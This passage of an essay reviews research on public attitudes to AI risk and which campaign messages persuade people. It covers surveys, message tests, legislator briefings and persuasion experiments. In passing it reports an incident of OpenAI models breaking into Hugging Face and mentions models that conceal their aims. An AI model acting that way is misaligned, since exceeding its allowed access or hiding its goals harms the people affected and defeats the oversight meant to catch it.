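The feeling cannot explain everything, because people also distinguished sharply between uses. They rated criminal misuse, surveillance of private life and control of warfare as the riskiest, and AI with a sense of humour as the safest. Uses rated as safer were usually also rated as more useful, but there were exceptions. Participants considered AI that creates valuable art fairly safe but useless, for example, while they considered a conversation partner for elderly people both fairly safe and useful.

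People's ratings of how likely a statement was to come true had no clear relation to how risky or how positive they found it. This would seem odd to analysts who multiply probability by harm, but participants may have rated the risk of each development on the assumption that it happened. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw lower risks and gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did.

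### Why general unease favours neither framing

One general worry about AI does not necessarily support the single-danger framing, since a person with a general unease may rate bias, scams and job loss all at nine out of ten without ranking any of them first. Separate worries would not prove that AI's dangers have different causes and remedies either, since people can distinguish between two harms that come from the same source.

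The evidence indicates that the public has both a general worry about AI and more specific ones. People who worry more about one AI risk usually worry more about others, and the profile studies mostly find groups that differ in how much they worry. But the correlations are only about 0.4, so people can also have specific concerns, and they clearly distinguish between uses of AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, too, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability for existential harm more than for immediate harm.

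The largest gap is loss of control, which none of the six risks that Rafe and colleagues used covers. The closest of Palm and colleagues' eight is the possibility of conscious robots. Fear of losing control could be part of the same general unease as fear of scams, or it could belong to a distinct group of people who care little about bias or privacy. Pollsters could find out from answers they already have. For example, CBS News and YouGov asked the same people about AI acting on its own and about its misuse, so someone with access to the individual responses could calculate how strongly the two fears correlate.

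## Which messages about AI risk move people

Campaigners have to decide which worries about AI to talk about first, whether or not those worries go together. Some strategists advise them to start with jobs and children, even if they fear extinction most. Others think campaigners should say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Both sides can cite evidence, but much of it measures different things.

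A message about AI risk can lead people to agree with it, to rank AI higher among political issues, or to act, for example by writing to a legislator. Agreement is the easiest to get. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that majorities of Americans saw the risks of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons not to develop it, but in June 2026 only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues.

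### From agreement to action

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested whether political messages about AI lead people to act. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. One statement promised new jobs, one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and one gave both sides. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

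Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The warning about jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The other two statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again around two months later, the statements no longer had any measurable effect on policy preferences.

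The warning about jobs neither increased nor reduced mobilization, although the paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces it. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, and they did not test a message about extinction. Their experiment is still a good reason to distrust what people say they would do, since only about one in fourteen of those who promised to sign did so.

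### The advice to start with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners not to build a public movement around that risk. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They argue that lobbyists and officials largely decide policy on issues voters care little about, so campaigners need many people to demand action. Three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not created that demand.

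They give three psychological reasons:

- People avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, they defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic.
- People remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

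A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is much easier for a parent to imagine. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until such a case was in the news in August 2025.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. The first reason also fits their own example badly, because a child's suicide is a reminder of death too. They discuss another awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did change attitudes. They attribute its effect to the fact that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, warnings of extinction by AI may fail because people lack a familiar example, and a real incident could supply one.

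In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people, roughly 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI as a lower priority than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 60 per cent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs, and 69 per cent of parents worried that their child might have a romantic relationship with an AI. Seismic Foundation said in its press release for *On the Razor's Edge* that people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) similarly reports that American voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat. On this view, campaigners only have to show people how AI affects what they already care about.

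Some people suggest that warnings about extinction have backfired. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay, cites a Seismic finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who also draw on Seismic's research, say that this concern had held steady at around 60 per cent. The figures probably come from different questions, so the apparent fall is weak evidence of a backlash.

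The advice also depends on turning anger about chatbots and suicide into rules that governments could use against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this anger will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. They admit that governments could stop at age limits for chatbots. Even an audit for harm to teenagers would not reveal a model that conceals its aims unless someone added a test for that.

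### What the message test measured

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages. For each question, they chose the message that would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would make them least likely to.

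This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high mark. A simple way to score the answers is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Across 15,945 questions, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as best 1,400 times and as worst 700 times, it would score 0.2. Every question has one best and one worst choice, so the scores average zero if all the messages appear equally often. A negative score means only that a message did worse than the others.

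| Theme | Overall result | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Especially strong among people over 65 with adult children |
| Children | High | The most consistent results across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Moderate | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | One message pulled the average down |
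| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk did poorly in almost every group. The paper's abstract exaggerates when it calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", since it ranked fourth among the youngest adults and second-worst in some other groups. Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality and mental health, though few Americans have any experience of such weapons. People may respond to a catastrophe if they can picture what would cause it.

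Three messages are too few to represent a theme. The weakest mental-health message was a story about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and removing it raised the theme's average to zero. A better set of messages about extinction might also have scored higher. The argument for loss of control has many steps, so short messages put it at a particular disadvantage.

The scores are also only relative, so jobs would come first even if the messages about jobs moved almost nobody, as long as the others moved fewer people. Participants predicted their own behaviour, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. Their focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the winning theme, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

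### The case for saying it plainly

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that people should say what they believe about AI's dangers, "loudly and often". He thinks listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about jobs also risk losing people's trust if their real motive comes out.

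ControlAI has used the direct approach with legislators. It began briefing British parliamentarians on extinction risk in September 2024 and asked them to support a public statement. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that a public stance is a verifiable sign of understanding. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, after more than 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. They included 93 members of the two houses at Westminster. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading the effort in the House of Lords.

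A public signature is better evidence than a survey answer because it is an action. But signing is a small step for a legislator, and those who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic. There was also no comparison group of legislators who heard about jobs instead. A private meeting also gives time for questions, unlike an advertisement. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to legislators and journalists, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that these produced only five to ten of the signatures. The campaign therefore shows that a direct warning can persuade legislators in person, but not that it can mobilize voters.

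### Can people change their minds about extinction?

Soares also tried to persuade a general audience with a 13-minute talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

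| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges. The average, based on the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

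Newcomers' views shifted most, which is encouraging for public outreach. But they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and their estimates were already high before Soares spoke. They may also have felt pressure to agree with him, since he helped write the study. The study had no comparison group. It also had no later survey, so the effect might have faded within weeks, as it did in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

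Randomized experiments also show that people can change their minds about AI after reading about it. In a May 2024 experiment published in Science Communication (2025), researchers divided 3,165 Americans into three groups. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks to areas such as jobs, health care and education, another read a parallel article on its benefits, and the third saw only a definition of AI. The articles changed both what people expected from AI and how much they supported its development. Bingaman and others found much smaller effects in 2021 with single sentences. In their experiment, 55 per cent supported developing AI after reading a negative sentence that mentioned the end of humanity, compared with 59 per cent after a positive one and 58 per cent after neither. A single sentence may be too short to persuade many people.

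*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer warning. Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms, and the views of the 97 people in the analysis shifted substantially. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms, such as saying that models "think", but this wording made little or no difference. The result suggests that words like "rogue", which Heidy Khlaaf has complained misleads people about AI, may matter less, at least at first, than what a text says about the danger. The analysis included only people who passed a reading test, so busier readers might react less.

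In a smaller pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent of participants said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. None of these studies compared a warning about extinction with an equally long one about jobs or children. They show that people can take extinction more seriously after hearing the argument, which Trippenbach and colleagues were too quick to doubt. But the studies don't show that extinction is the best message for a campaign.

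### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

The reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 suggest what a direct message about AI risk has to overcome. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the explanations people gave in a second survey, in which 31 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more, 23 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not yet a threat. Only 9 per cent said people would keep AI under control, and 3 per cent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

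Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The comparison may have shown how serious the signatories thought the danger was, but it also gave people something to reject. Some who rejected the statement still wanted someone to monitor AI or worried that governments would use it against their own citizens, so they might have supported many of the same laws as people who agreed with it.

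These answers don't closely match the theory that people avoid thinking about death, since most critics disputed the danger's size or timing, though people may not recognize their own avoidance. The "not yet" objection better fits the advice to talk about nearer harms, as does Choi's 2023 finding that people saw more risk in AI when a text placed its effects in the near future. But one respondent thought AI could not be close to causing extinction because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. That was more natural to say in 2023 than after the incidents of 2026.

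### Did 2026 overturn the advice?

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence that a real incident can make the danger more believable. In July and August, the firm played scripts about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. The first script moved from present problems to catastrophic ones and cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched.

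The script that worked best began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then described the break-in, then warned of future catastrophe, and ended with specific laws. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' advice about where to start, but it doesn't support leaving extinction out. However, Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have helped. Participants in the first round had already supported the proposed laws whether or not they feared catastrophe, so a campaign might not need to mention catastrophe to win support for those laws.

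By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and politicians from both parties were calling for limits. This challenges the claim that warnings about loss of control cannot attract broad support, but it doesn't show that those warnings caused the change. People can want a slowdown to protect their jobs. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI was quickly becoming an important issue for voters, who saw it as a risk to the economy as well as to society. Incidents and Amodei's reversal may also have mattered more than any campaign. The advice of 2025 assumed that people had no real example of AI acting on its own, which was no longer true by autumn 2026, after several such cases.

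A randomized experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would give four groups different messages: one about jobs, one about children, one about extinction, and one that starts with present harms and goes on to extinction. A fifth group would get no message. The messages would be the same length, come from the same kind of speaker, and ask for the same action. Researchers would then record what people believed, where they ranked AI among political issues, and whether they actually contacted a legislator, and would check again a few months later. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a neutral body to help campaigners use research on audiences, and that body might be suited to running the experiment.

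The experiment would have to be large because so few people act. If 3 per cent acted after one message and 4 per cent after another, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Five groups would require about 26,500 people, roughly 25 times as many as took the Seismic message test.

Asking every group to take the same action matters as much as how many people act. A message about children could prompt people to send thousands of emails demanding age limits on chatbots. A child-safety group would call that a success, but the emails would do little for someone who wants to stop superintelligence.
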